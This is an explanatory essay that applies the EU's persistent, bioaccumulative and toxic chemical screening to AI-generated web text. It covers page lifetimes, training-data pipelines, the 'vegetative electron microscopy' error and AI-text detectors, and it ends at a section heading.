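# Screening AI-generated content for persistence and accumulation in future training data

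## How chemicals are screened, and how web text becomes training data

Chemical regulators use PBT screening to pick out substances for strict control before anyone has proved that they do harm in the environment. PBT stands for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, meaning that a substance breaks down slowly, builds up in living things and harms them at low concentrations. The insecticide DDT is the standard example. Regulators act on these three properties because the damage may take decades to show and longer to repair.

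AI-generated text, meaning text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote, resembles such a substance at least superficially. People publish it on the web, where some of it stays for years, and AI developers collect web pages in bulk to train new models. If learning from it makes those models worse, the text is arguably persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT). Writers on AI already speak of "data pollution", but there appears to be no published scheme that applies the PBT criteria to text. Building one would require knowing what chemical regulators do and why, and how web pages become training data.

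### Why some chemicals get special treatment

Regulators usually judge a chemical by comparing the estimated exposure of people and wildlife with the level below which toxicologists expect no harm. The chemical passes if the estimated exposure is below that level. Regulators call a chemical's capacity to do harm its hazard, and use risk for the harm expected once exposure is taken into account. Bleach is a considerable hazard, but it poses little risk in a locked cupboard. The European Union's main law on chemicals, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), came into force in 2007 and builds on this comparison of estimated exposure with the level expected to be harmless.

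REACH drops it for PBT substances because nobody can estimate their long-term effects, or long-term exposure to them, reliably enough. This reason comes from the relevant annex, which the EU's General Court quotes in a 2021 judgment reprinted in the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.196* (2023).

The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023) summarizes the concern about PBT substances. They accumulate in organisms across the food web. Their concentration in the environment does not readily fall when emissions fall, and their long-term effects are often hard to predict. Some travel far enough to contaminate regions where nobody ever used them.

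Special treatment is justified only if the harm is both hard to predict and hard to undo. If the harm were easy to undo, a regulator could let industry go ahead and call a halt at the first sign of trouble, and if it were predictable, the ordinary calculation would be enough. Early signs of trouble are also easy to miss, according to the public draft of *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment Chapter R.11* (2017) from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which administers REACH. Exposure to these substances is typically low and prolonged, and the animals at the top of the food chain live long lives. ECHA concludes that nobody can use current methods to establish a "safe" concentration with enough confidence to calculate an acceptable risk.

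ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment Part C* (2017) lays out a company's duty in three steps. The company compares its substance with the PBT criteria. If the substance meets them, the company estimates how much of it escapes into the environment, and by what routes, during manufacture and use. The company must then minimise those releases, and it cannot argue that they are small enough to be safe. A substance that meets the criteria also becomes eligible for the list of chemicals that companies may use only with official authorisation.

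A hazard finding shortens the risk assessment but does not replace it. Officials still have to show that the substance is released and where it goes, though they do not have to establish a safe dose first. A court case over two silicone compounds, D4 and D5, illustrates this. In 2018 the Commission barred both from wash-off cosmetics at concentrations of 0.1 per cent by weight or more, and the silicone producers sued. They argued that the Commission had treated any emission as a risk without quantifying it, and so had demanded zero risk. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in November 2023. According to the University of Copenhagen's summary of the ruling, the restriction did rest on a risk assessment, because the underlying studies indicated that D4 and D5 reaching the water could pose a risk.

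### The thresholds

Annex XIII of REACH, the *Criteria for the Identification of Persistent, Bioaccumulative and Toxic Substances*, sets the limits and defines a stricter class, "very persistent and very bioaccumulative" (vPvB).

| Property | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in sea water | over 60 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | over 40 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | over 180 days | over 180 days |
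| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor in aquatic species | over 2,000 | over 5,000 |
| Long-term no-effect concentration for aquatic organisms | below 0.01 mg/l, or a listed health hazard | no criterion |

A PBT substance must be persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, but it counts as persistent if its half-life exceeds the limit in any one of the five environments.

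A half-life is the time in which half of a substance disappears. After *t* days, a substance with a half-life of *h* days has shrunk to 2^(−*t*/*h*) of its original amount. After a year, about 0.2 per cent remains at the 40-day limit for fresh water, and about a quarter at the 180-day limit for marine sediment. The bioconcentration factor is the concentration of a substance in a fish or other aquatic animal divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. The no-effect concentration is the highest concentration at which organisms in long-term tests show no effect. A substance can also qualify as toxic if regulators class it as causing cancer, inherited mutations, reproductive harm or organ damage after repeated exposure.

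These limits are conventions. A substance with a half-life of 39 days in a river is hardly safer than one with a half-life of 41. A limit is useful if the property it is based on tracks the harm people worry about and if different laboratories can measure that property and agree. A threshold for text would have to meet the same two conditions.

The vPvB column has no toxicity criterion by design. ECHA reasons that a substance that lasts long enough and builds up strongly enough may reach high and unpredictable levels in people or wildlife, so long-term effects are possible even if laboratory tests find none. In 2016, for example, ECHA's risk committee found that the evidence did not show D5 to be toxic under the criteria, but the restriction covered it anyway. Bunke, Moch and colleagues (2020) go further in *PBT*, a review for the German Environment Agency, and would treat extreme persistence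 as a serious concern by itself.

The numbers in the table come from the 2011 version of Annex XIII. The European Commission carried them over unchanged into EU law on the classification and labelling of chemicals, and added confirmed endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, to the substances that count as toxic. These rules have applied to new substances since 1 May 2025, with a deadline of 1 November 2026 for substances that were on the market before May 2025. Under the same rules, a mixture counts as a PBT if a single PBT ingredient makes up at least 0.1 per cent of its weight.

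### Cheap tests first, then expensive ones

Measuring a chemical's half-life in river sediment, or its bioconcentration factor in live fish, takes time, money and animals. Regulators cannot require these tests for every chemical in commerce, so REACH works in two tiers. In the screening tier, a company mostly uses information it already has. It has to move to the assessment tier and produce the more demanding test data only if that information raises a suspicion.

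ECHA gives cut-offs for screening chemicals for persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity. A substance is not persistent if microbes remove at least 70 per cent of the dissolved carbon in a 28-day test. To screen for bioaccumulation, chemists compare the substance's concentrations in water and in octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat. If the concentration in octanol is no more than about 32,000 times that in water (a logarithm of 4.5), the substance normally counts as not bioaccumulative in aquatic life. A substance is suspected of being toxic if a concentration below 0.1 mg/l harms half the organisms in a short-term test, and it counts as toxic if that concentration is below 0.01 mg/l.

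The screening tests for persistence and bioaccumulation are deliberately asymmetric. A good result can clear a substance if nothing else contradicts it, but a bad result only marks the substance as "potentially" persistent or bioaccumulative. To confirm a concern, a company needs second-tier data on degradation in simulated surface water, sediment or soil, on uptake in fish, and on long-term effects in algae, water fleas and fish. Persistence is tested first in that tier, then bioaccumulation, then toxicity, so a substance found not to persist normally drops out before any animals are exposed to it. A company that can show tight control of exposure can instead skip the tests and treat its substance as if it were a PBT, with all the duties that follow.

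The assessment also covers what a substance breaks down into. A chemical that breaks down in a week still counts as persistent if it turns into something that lasts for decades. This rule is also relevant to text, which people and machines constantly rewrite.

When evidence at either tier conflicts, REACH requires a weight-of-evidence determination, in which experts assemble all the relevant results, whatever each one suggests alone, and judge them together by quality and consistency. One example is BCPS, a chemical used in plastics. Its bioconcentration factor in fish is 82, far below the threshold of 2,000, so it would have passed on that measure alone. But ECHA's *Weight-of-evidence in PBT assessment* (2023) reports that monitoring found BCPS accumulating in people and in wildlife at several levels of the food web. Seals and fish-eating birds carried more of it than fish did, and in rats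 it accumulated in fatty tissue, with an elimination half-life of 12 days. In 2023 the EU identified BCPS as very persistent and very bioaccumulative.

The silicone producers ran into the limits of this sort of judgement in a second case. They wanted food-web data, some of which favoured their products, to count as much as the bioconcentration factor. In *Global Silicones Council and Others v ECHA and Others* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that experts must consider all the evidence but give priority to relevant and reliable bioconcentration data, since the law defines bioaccumulation by the bioconcentration factor. The ruling can be reconciled with the BCPS decision, because a measurement in fish can be sound and still be of little use for assessing accumulation in seals, which breathe air.

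The procedure also makes mistakes. Bunke and colleagues reviewed 53 substances that screening had flagged and an expert group had then cleared. The evidence supported the clearance well for 23 of them. For 22, some evidence pointed the other way, and for 8, strong evidence suggested that the substance was a PBT after all. Where results had conflicted, the expert group had favoured those that pointed to "not persistent" or "not bioaccumulative". The agency had hand-picked the cases, so 8 in 53 is not the scheme's overall error rate, but the review does show that the second tier can clear substances that the first tier was right to flag.

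### From a web page to a training set

Suppose a gardening site publishes a page written by a language model about pruning apple trees. A crawler, which is a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page it reaches, may eventually copy the page. The best-known collection of such copies belongs to the nonprofit Common Crawl, which releases dated snapshots of the public web. Each snapshot is called a crawl, and crawls supply most of the text that developers use for pretraining, the first stage of training a language model.

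Web crawls are heavily processed before they become training data. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 18 million English pages from Common Crawl, containing 17.69 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), through the usual steps. A scraper first separates the main text of each page from menus, advertisements and footers. Filters then apply fixed rules to drop pages that are in the wrong language, are too short, or contain too many odd symbols or too much repetition. Each of three widely used sets of rules left between 5.06 and 7.04 billion unique tokens, so 60 to 71 per cent of the raw text was discarded.

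The apple page would probably pass these rules easily, because language models produce tidy paragraphs of ordinary length and none of the rules checks who or what wrote a page. The rules are also imprecise. Yu and colleagues had a separate language model judge 5,000 pages, and it rated between 31 and 65 per cent of the pages a given rule removed as worth keeping.

Deduplication comes next. Software keeps a compact record of the text it has already processed and discards repeats. If another site has copied the apple page word for word, the software should discard one copy. A paraphrase may well stay, because a program that looks for repeated strings treats it as new text.

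Until recently the cleaning would have ended there, but developers have begun to use language models for it. ReScraper is a small model that removes the clutter from a raw page, then keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites what remains. It learned to rewrite using pages that another model had marked for deletion but that still scored at least 1 out of 5 for educational value. A page that a person wrote can therefore come out of the pipeline as AI-generated text. Because the developer makes it on purpose, the rewritten page is synthetic data, which people in the field distinguish from model output that a crawler happens to collect.

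Developers then mix the remaining text with other material, such as books and computer code, in proportions they choose, to make the training set. A model can train on the same page, such as the apple page, several times. Yu and colleagues trained one of their models on 28.8 billion tokens, although their cleaned data held only 7.44 billion unique ones, so that model went through the data almost four times. A larger model went through it more than seven times.

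The model learns from the page by predicting its tokens one after another. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, towards values that would have predicted better. Most pages leave only a slight change across a very large number of parameters. The finished model does not store the apple page as a file, although a model can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in its training data.

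Then somebody asks the new model about apple trees and posts the answer on another site, where the next crawl finds it. A phrase from the first page, or a mistake about when to prune, may reappear on the second. Usually it will not, because thousands of other pages also shaped the same parameters. This loop from page to model to page exists, but its strength has to be measured, and what enters it will not necessarily accumulate.

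### The argument for screening text

In this comparison the web stands in for the river and the training set for the body of the fish. A person who wants to carry PBT screening over to text has to defend five premises:

1. AI-generated text persists: once it is online, crawlers can go on collecting it for a long time.
2. It builds up in training sets, or its peculiarities grow stronger from one model to the next.
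3. It harms the models that learn from it.
4. The harm is hard to reverse.
5. Text has measurable properties on which developers or regulators could screen in advance.

If all five hold, there is a case for limiting text that fails the screen before anyone has shown damage to a particular model.

The first three premises correspond to the letters P, B and T. Most of the worry behind premise 3 concerns model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models trained over generations on model output. There is already evidence against the crudest version of the premise, that any AI-generated text does damage. Yu and colleagues found that models trained on ReScraper's output, which includes rewritten pages, scored 3.8 to 4.7 per cent higher on a broad set of tasks than models trained on the best competing version of the same crawl, and that the rewriting contributed to the gain. A defensible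 version of premise 3 has to specify which text does damage, and how much of it. One could also try to rest the case on persistence and accumulation alone, as the vPvB class does.

Premise 4 matters more than its place in the list suggests. Chemical regulators may skip calculating a safe dose because a chemical approved by mistake would stay in the environment for decades. A developer who trains a disappointing model might be able to go back to an older crawl, filter it more strictly and train again. That would be expensive, but far easier than removing a pesticide from the sea. The more feasible it is, the weaker the argument for acting on hazard alone instead of using the ordinary method of watching for harm and correcting it.

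Chemists were lucky with premise 5. They can quickly measure how a small sample of a substance divides between octanol and water, and the result predicts a good deal about what the substance will do in a fish years later. The equivalent for text would be a measurement of a page, or of a sample of a model's output, that predicts what the text will do to a model nobody has trained yet.

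## Persistence: how long AI-generated text stays available

A half-life for text has to be the time after which half of a batch of texts is no longer available, because text does not break down the way a pesticide in a river does under sunlight, water and microbes. A page disappears when its owner deletes it, stops paying for the domain or puts something else at the same address. Copies that other people made earlier are unaffected.

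How long AI-generated text stays available depends heavily on where it is stored. Suppose a gardening site with an AI-generated page on pruning apple trees closes. The page disappears from the live web, so later crawls cannot collect it there. Earlier crawls that collected the page still contain it, as do the datasets that developers built from those crawls. A model trained on the page keeps whatever it learned until its developer retires or retrains it.

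### Release, loss and stock

The simplest way to relate half-life to quantity is to treat the live web as a single box. Let *S* be the number of AI-generated pages online and *R* the number of new ones per day, and suppose that a constant fraction *k* of the stock disappears each day. Then

d*S*/d*t* = *R* − *kS*, with *k* = ln 2 / *h*,

where *h* is the half-life in days. The stock stops growing when losses equal releases, which happens at *S* = *Rh* / ln 2.

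If a publisher puts out 100 pages a day and the pages have a half-life of 100 days, the number still available levels off at about 14,400. With a half-life of ten years, it levels off at about 527,000. Starting from zero, the number reaches half its final level after one half-life and 99.9 per cent of it after about ten half-lives, which takes under three years for the short-lived pages and about a century for the long-lived ones.

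Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, ran the chemical version of this calculation. Their model world has three compartments: the lower atmosphere, the top 100 metres of the ocean and the top 10 centimetres of soil. They released hypothetical chemicals into its air at a constant rate. Chemicals with a half-life of 2 days reached 99.9 per cent of their final amount in 20 days. Chemicals with a half-life of 2,000 days, about five and a half years, took between 33 and 48.5 years, depending on how readily they moved into soil, and ended up more than 500 times as abundant. (Degradation alone would have given a factor of 1,000, but some of the long-lived chemical escaped to the stratosphere, the deep ocean and deep soil.)

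In a second run, emissions rose steadily for ten years, fell for another ten and then stopped. The 2-day chemical rose and fell with them. The 2,000-day chemical kept building up for four and a half years after emissions began to fall, and declined slowly after they ended. The one-box equation gives the same pattern for web pages. If publication followed the same schedule, a stock of pages with a half-life of 100 days would peak about 100 days after publication peaked. With a half-life of ten years, the stock would peak almost six years after publication, and would still be at 87 per cent of its maximum when publication stopped.

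Some chemists call a short-lived substance "pseudo-persistent" if constant release keeps its level high. Cousins and colleagues reject the term. They argue that a ban would clear such a substance within weeks, whereas contamination from a truly persistent one would remain for years or decades after a ban. The term is still handy, but their objection supplies the right test for text, which is how quickly the amount available to developers would fall if everyone stopped publishing AI-generated text.

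### How long web pages last

People usually quote very short lifetimes for web pages. In 1997 Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, put the expected lifetime at 44 days, according to *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009). The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) says he cited averages of 40 to 100 days. Later measurements gave longer lifetimes.

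The best-known study of how long web pages last is the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024). The researchers drew about 91,000 pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023 and tried to open them all in October 2023. They counted a page as gone only if its address no longer worked at all or the server returned one of nine unambiguous error codes. A quarter of the pages were gone. For about a third of these, the whole domain had disappeared, and for the rest, the site was still running without the page.

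If pages disappear at a constant rate and a share *s* survives after *t* years, the half-life is *t* ln 2 / (−ln *s*). The table gives this half-life for five of Pew's eleven years, assuming each year's pages were crawled in spring.

| Year of crawl | Gone by October 2023 | Time since crawl | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 38% | about 10.5 years | 15 years |
| 2016 | 30% | about 7.5 years | 15 years |
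| 2019 | 32% | about 4.5 years | 8 years |
| 2021 | 22% | about 2.5 years | 7 years |
| 2023 | 8% | about 0.5 years | 4 years |

The implied half-life nearly quadruples with age, whereas a constant rate of loss would produce roughly the same half-life in every row. At the 2023 sample's rate, about 17 per cent of the 2013 pages would have been left, but 62 per cent were. The rate of loss also slows for posts on Twitter (now X), over a much shorter time. Chapekis and colleagues followed nearly 5 million posts in spring 2023 and found 10 per cent gone within a week but only 15 per cent within a month. At the first week's rate, more than a third would have gone in that month.

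The likely reason is that the web mixes short-lived and long-lived pages. If half of all new pages had a half-life of one year and the other half had a half-life of twenty, a batch would lose 27 per cent of its pages in the first year, but 35 per cent would still be there after ten years, because almost all the remaining pages would be long-lived ones. Half the batch would be gone after about 3.2 years. With that figure as the half-life, the one-box formula would give a stock that levels off at about 171,000 pages if 100 were added each day. The true level would be about 553,000, and long-lived pages would make up 95 per cent of it. A median lifetime, which most studies report, can therefore badly understate how much text accumulates.

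Data from the crawler's side support the mixture. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, used 51 of Common Crawl's snapshots from 2020 to 2025 and asked what share of the domains in one crawl turned up again in later ones. No single exponential curve fitted. Their data did fit a model with a permanent core, which the crawler always revisits, and a shell that turns over:

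*g*(Δ*t*) = κ + (1 − κ) *c* α^Δ*t*

Here *g* is the share that reappears after a time Δ*t*, κ is the core's share of all domains, *c* is the chance that the crawler visits a shell domain, and α is the fraction of the shell that survives each time step. The estimated core share was about 40 per cent. This is a rough upper limit for pages, since a domain can last while all its content changes, and it partly reflects which sites Common Crawl keeps visiting. When Paris and colleagues fitted the model to individual addresses on German academic websites, the core was only about 6 per cent.

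Text inside a surviving page follows a similar pattern. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) sorts Wikipedia content into eight groups. Nothing was replaced in two of them, and in the other six the replacement rate fell as the content aged.

In a larger study than Pew's, *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024) took 27.3 million web addresses first archived between 1996 and 2021 from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection. They report much shorter lifetimes than Pew, with a half-life of nine years for home pages and one year for pages deeper inside a site, but they calculated both from only the 7.4 million addresses that were already dead in 2023. An address first archived in 2020 and dead by 2023 cannot have lasted much more than three years, however long other addresses from 2020 survive. The project's poster of the same title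 (2024) gives half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s and between six months and three years for those from 2003 to 2021. Part of that fall may be real, but if these figures also come from dead addresses only, the method would produce a fall by itself. About 40 per cent of all the addresses first archived from 2012 to 2021 were still alive in 2023, which suggests a half-life of very roughly five years, not far from Pew's.

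Pew's own numbers probably err the other way, undercounting lost pages, because its design would miss pages that return a normal status code after their content is gone. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) found that 11.8 per cent of a set of cited addresses were dead judging by status codes, but 16.0 per cent no longer served the cited content, since some led to disguised error pages, substitutes or parked domains.

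So a half-life of several years is a fair summary for ordinary web pages, with a wide spread. Even a one-year half-life is about twice the longest limit that REACH sets for any chemical in any environment.

### Do AI-written pages last as long?

No published study appears to follow AI-generated pages from publication to deletion. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

AI-generated text may turn over faster because of where it sits. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that pages a language model had written or edited were most common on the domains with the fewest important links pointing to them. They made up 27.5 per cent of pages there in August 2026, compared with 11.6 per cent on the best-connected domains. Poorly linked domains are the most likely to belong to the shell that Paris and colleagues describe. If they do, the average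 AI-generated page should disappear sooner than the average human one. This inference combines two separate findings, and nobody has measured whether it holds.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) provides the closest thing to survival data. He and Govindan used pages from Common Crawl and Bing search results to identify 10,996 websites whose prose was mostly machine-written, and could still open 10,070 of them (92 per cent). This is not a survival rate because the crawled pages date from between January 2020 and July 2026, many of the sites were new, and a site that blocks automated visitors looks the same as one that has closed.

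He and Govindan also show that a web address can outlast its original text. Of the AI-written sites they found through Bing, 1,669 had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. About a fifth of those had previously been unused or parked, and another 14 per cent had once been active but had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022. CGS.org belonged to a nonprofit called the Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. A link checker would record that address as still working, although machine-written text had replaced the human writing.

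Shared ownership also complicates the one-box model, in which pages disappear more or less independently. One group of 18 sites in their data shared a single advertising account and held more than 290,000 posts. If the advertising stops paying, one person can take all of them down in an afternoon, so AI-generated pages may well disappear in large blocks.

AI-generated text on the live web is probably a mixture of the two cases that Cousins and colleagues distinguish. A large part of it would disappear within a few years if publication stopped, so it is at most pseudo-persistent. The rest would stay up for a decade or longer.

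### Saved copies

A page can enter a saved dataset if it is online for a single crawler visit. Common Crawl takes a snapshot about once a month. A page with a half-life of 100 days that goes up just after one snapshot has an 81 per cent chance of still being online for the next, 30 days later. The crawler may not visit the page, but a short life online does little to prevent copying.

Copies last because people keep them on purpose. Common Crawl has published more than 90 snapshots since 2013, each with 2 to 3 billion web addresses, and Paris and colleagues list more than half a dozen public training datasets that draw on them, including C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb. Archives also copy one another. The Internet Archive found about half of the dead pages from Pew's general sample in the Wayback Machine, and nearly all of those from the sample's last three years, because the Wayback Machine had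 by then taken in Common Crawl's recent data.

Saved collections can be lost too. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) identifies 824 dead repositories of European research, although the Wayback Machine had snapshots of 680 of them. Copyright holders sometimes force a dataset offline. But these are decisions and accidents, and no steady rate describes them, so quoting a half-life for an archived page would be spurious precision. If all publication of AI-generated text stopped tomorrow, the amount in existing crawls would not fall at all. By the test that Cousins and colleagues propose, this is real persistence, and it makes the short lives of many web pages much less reassuring. (It also keeps old human writing available, which is why developers may value crawls from before 2022.)

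### A nonsense phrase in trained models

Once a model has learned a text, there is no page to delete, so the practical test of persistence is whether the model still produces it. The best-documented case is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes no known technique.

In November 2022 a Russian chemist who writes under a pseudonym noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper and commented on PubPeer, a website for discussing research. According to Retraction Watch (2025), which reports on misconduct and error in science, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found the phrase in several other papers, most of them with Iranian authors. He suspected it came from a 1959 article set in two columns. In that article, "vegetative" is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that reads straight across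 the page joins them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to the scanning error in two papers from the 1950s and to an unrelated translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a small slip turns "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, into "vegetative electron microscopy". This mistake appeared in two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. By April 2025 the phrase appeared in 22 papers. One had been retracted, and Elsevier had first defended the wording in a paper it published, then issued a correction.

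Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by having them continue snippets of the original papers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently completed the snippets with the nonsense term, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Based on what is known about each model's training data, the researchers concluded that the models had most likely learned the term from Common Crawl.

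The evidence does not fully support their suggestion that the term may now be permanently embedded in AI systems. Developers usually pretrain each new generation of models from scratch, so GPT-4o probably learned the phrase again from its training data rather than inheriting it from GPT-3's weights. A model's weights do preserve an error unchanged for as long as the model is in use, but developers replace models every year or so and have already replaced all of these, while the saved text has lasted. This is also a single phrase, chosen because it had lasted, so it cannot show how often errors persist.

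The phrase came from a scanning error and a translation error, and it entered the crawl through papers written before language models were in use, though Magazinov suspects that these models later helped to spread it. A screen that looked only at AI-generated text would have missed the original error. Deleting every document that contains the phrase would also remove the articles explaining that it is nonsense.

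### Is persistence enough by itself?

Cousins and colleagues want regulators to act on high persistence alone, with no need to show that a chemical bioaccumulates or is toxic. They call this the "P-sufficient" approach. Their argument has four premises:

1. If people keep releasing a highly persistent substance, its level in the environment keeps rising and it spreads widely.
2. The higher the level, the more likely it is that some effect will follow, including effects that nobody has thought to test for.
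3. Once an effect comes to light, removing the substance is slow and costly, and across most of the environment impossible.
4. Highly persistent chemicals have a bad record, so persistence is a reasonable stand-in for harm that nobody has yet found.

Scientists have a bad record of recognising the harms of persistent chemicals early. In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock concluded that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in fridges and spray cans, posed "no conceivable hazard". Researchers soon discovered that they destroy stratospheric ozone, but large-scale production had begun more than forty years earlier. Researchers also discovered the harms of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) and the fluorinated "forever chemicals" long after production began.

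Some chemists criticise the approach too. In *Improving our understanding of the environmental persistence of chemicals* (2021), a report on an industry-sponsored workshop, Whale, Parsons and colleagues object that substances known to degrade readily fail the standard screening tests between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. They say regulators need a full weight-of-evidence assessment of persistence if it alone is to decide a case. The same caution applies to web pages, whose estimated half-life ranges from one year to fifteen depending on the sample and on how a dead page is defined.

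For text, premise 1 holds for the amount but not for the concentration, because the stock of human writing grows alongside the stock of machine writing, whereas the ocean does not grow when a factory pollutes it. If people and machines publish pages in equal numbers and the pages last equally long, machine text settles at half the web, whether that lifetime is a week or a century. At the same publishing rates, if machine pages have a half-life of one year and human pages four, the machine share settles at a fifth. The share depends on how long machine text lasts compared with human text, and nobody has made that comparison.

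Premise 3 is also weaker for text, since developers can filter an old crawl more strictly and train again, but it is hard to know which pages to leave out. No one noticed the phrase about microscopy until decades after the badly scanned source was printed, and a less absurd error could go unnoticed for longer.

Premises 2 and 4 depend on what kind of thing is persisting. Cousins and colleagues apply their rule to organic chemicals and leave out water, nitrogen, salts and minerals, which last indefinitely but which no one wants to ban for that reason. Long-lived organic chemicals have often been harmful. Lasting text has no such record, so its long life is not grounds for controlling it. Laws, encyclopedias and scientific papers last because people judge them worth keeping and work to preserve them. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) describes an automated archiver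 for the website of a Pakistani school in Tehran, intended to spare later pupils the loss of memory that the author's own generation had suffered. The Internet Archive reports that its project for wikis has repaired more than 30 million broken links.

Someone could restrict the rule to AI-generated text, but they would then need a separate argument that being AI-generated is itself a problem. A correct AI-generated page on pruning apple trees is more useful if it stays online for ten years than if it disappears after one.

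Persistence still matters for deciding which harmful text to deal with first. A page with the wrong pruning dates is exposed to about 120 monthly crawls if it stays online for ten years, but usually to none if its owner corrects it within a week.

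## How much of the web is AI-generated, and how it is measured

The number of AI-generated pages that future crawls collect depends on how many are online and how long they stay there. Studies published in 2026 give figures including 10, 24 and 35 per cent for the prevalence of AI-generated text, meaning the share of pages or sites in a stated population that contain it. Much of the variation comes from researchers counting different things, and the rest has no agreed explanation.

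### How detectors work

Web pages are rarely labeled as human-written or AI-generated, so researchers use detectors, programs that classify pages from their text alone. The large studies of the web follow two designs.

The first is a trained classifier, a model that learns to tell texts by people from texts by language models using examples of both. The classifiers in these studies come from the company Pangram Labs. Its free research version, Open Pangram, is a small language model that the company trained further on human texts, AI-generated texts and AI-edited human texts. It gives each text a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and the researcher chooses the score at which to flag a text.

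The second design, Binoculars, needs no labelled examples. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Language models favour likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity. But an odd request produces odd text, and a pruning guide in the voice of a pirate is full of unlikely words even if a model wrote it. Shportko and Verbitsky (2026), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, describe how Binoculars gets round this with two closely related models:

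score = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity of the two models

The ratio's numerator measures how improbable the actual words are under one model. The denominator measures how improbable that model's own predictions are under the other model, at the same points in the text. An unusual subject raises both, so the ratio stays low if a model wrote the text. Human texts score around 1, and texts below a cut-off of about 0.90 are classified as AI-generated.

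A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-generated texts it flags. Its specificity is the share of human texts it does not flag, so a specificity of 0.99 means it wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts. Both depend on the texts being tested. He and Govindan found that their system, which uses Binoculars, misclassified htmlbible.com as AI-generated because the Bible is so common in training data that language models predict it easily. On one dataset they cite, Binoculars also missed more of the shorter AI-generated texts, 20 per cent at 128 tokens compared with 4 per cent at 256 tokens.

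The two designs also give different results on texts that a person and a model wrote together. Visokay and colleagues ran both on 258 such texts, in which the model had typically produced about three-quarters of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged 94 per cent of them and Binoculars flagged 34 per cent. Neither result is plainly wrong, since it is debatable whether such texts should count as AI-generated.

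Newer language models are a more serious problem for Binoculars. When He and Govindan developed their system in 2025, it reliably caught sites made with Wix's AI website builder. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the system caught none of 67 new sites. The median page on the new sites scored 0.97, close to human writing, compared with 0.86 before the overhaul. The system also missed sites that the researchers made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but He and Govindan estimate that running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, against about $300 for Binoculars.

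### From flagged pages to a true share

The share of pages a detector flags is not the share that is AI-generated, since it includes human pages flagged by mistake and leaves out the AI-generated pages that the detector missed. Let *p* be the true share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flagged share *f* is then

*f* = *p* · *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)

and solving for *p* gives

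*p* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and the same formula can correct a detector's count of AI-generated pages. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 12 per cent of pages. The true share is (0.12 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.84, or about 13.1 per cent. The raw count is slightly too low here because missed pages outnumber false alarms.

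The corrected share is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. If the specificity is really 0.955, the same 12 per cent implies a true share of 9.3 per cent. If the specificity is 0.99 but the sensitivity is only 0.5, the true share is 22.4 per cent.

An estimate of the total can be accurate even when the detector misclassifies many individual pages. He and Govindan give the example of a web on which 5 per cent of sites are machine-written and a detector that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 sites, it flags all 500 machine-written ones and 95 human ones, so about one flag in six is wrong. If a quarter of the sites were machine-written, the same detector would flag 2,500 sites correctly and 75 wrongly, so about one flag in 34 would be wrong. The formula can correct the total for this error, but it cannot identify which flagged pages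 are human-written, which matters to a developer who wants to delete the flagged pages.

He and Govindan reduce the problem by judging whole sites. They score 15 pages from each site and feed the spread of scores to a simple classifier. Scoring 15 pages instead of one cut the share of machine-written sites missed from 15.2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and the share of human sites wrongly flagged from 0.70 per cent to 0.12 per cent. They measured these rates on sites they had built with older models, so the low miss rate no longer holds for sites built with the newest models.

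### A quarter of crawled pages

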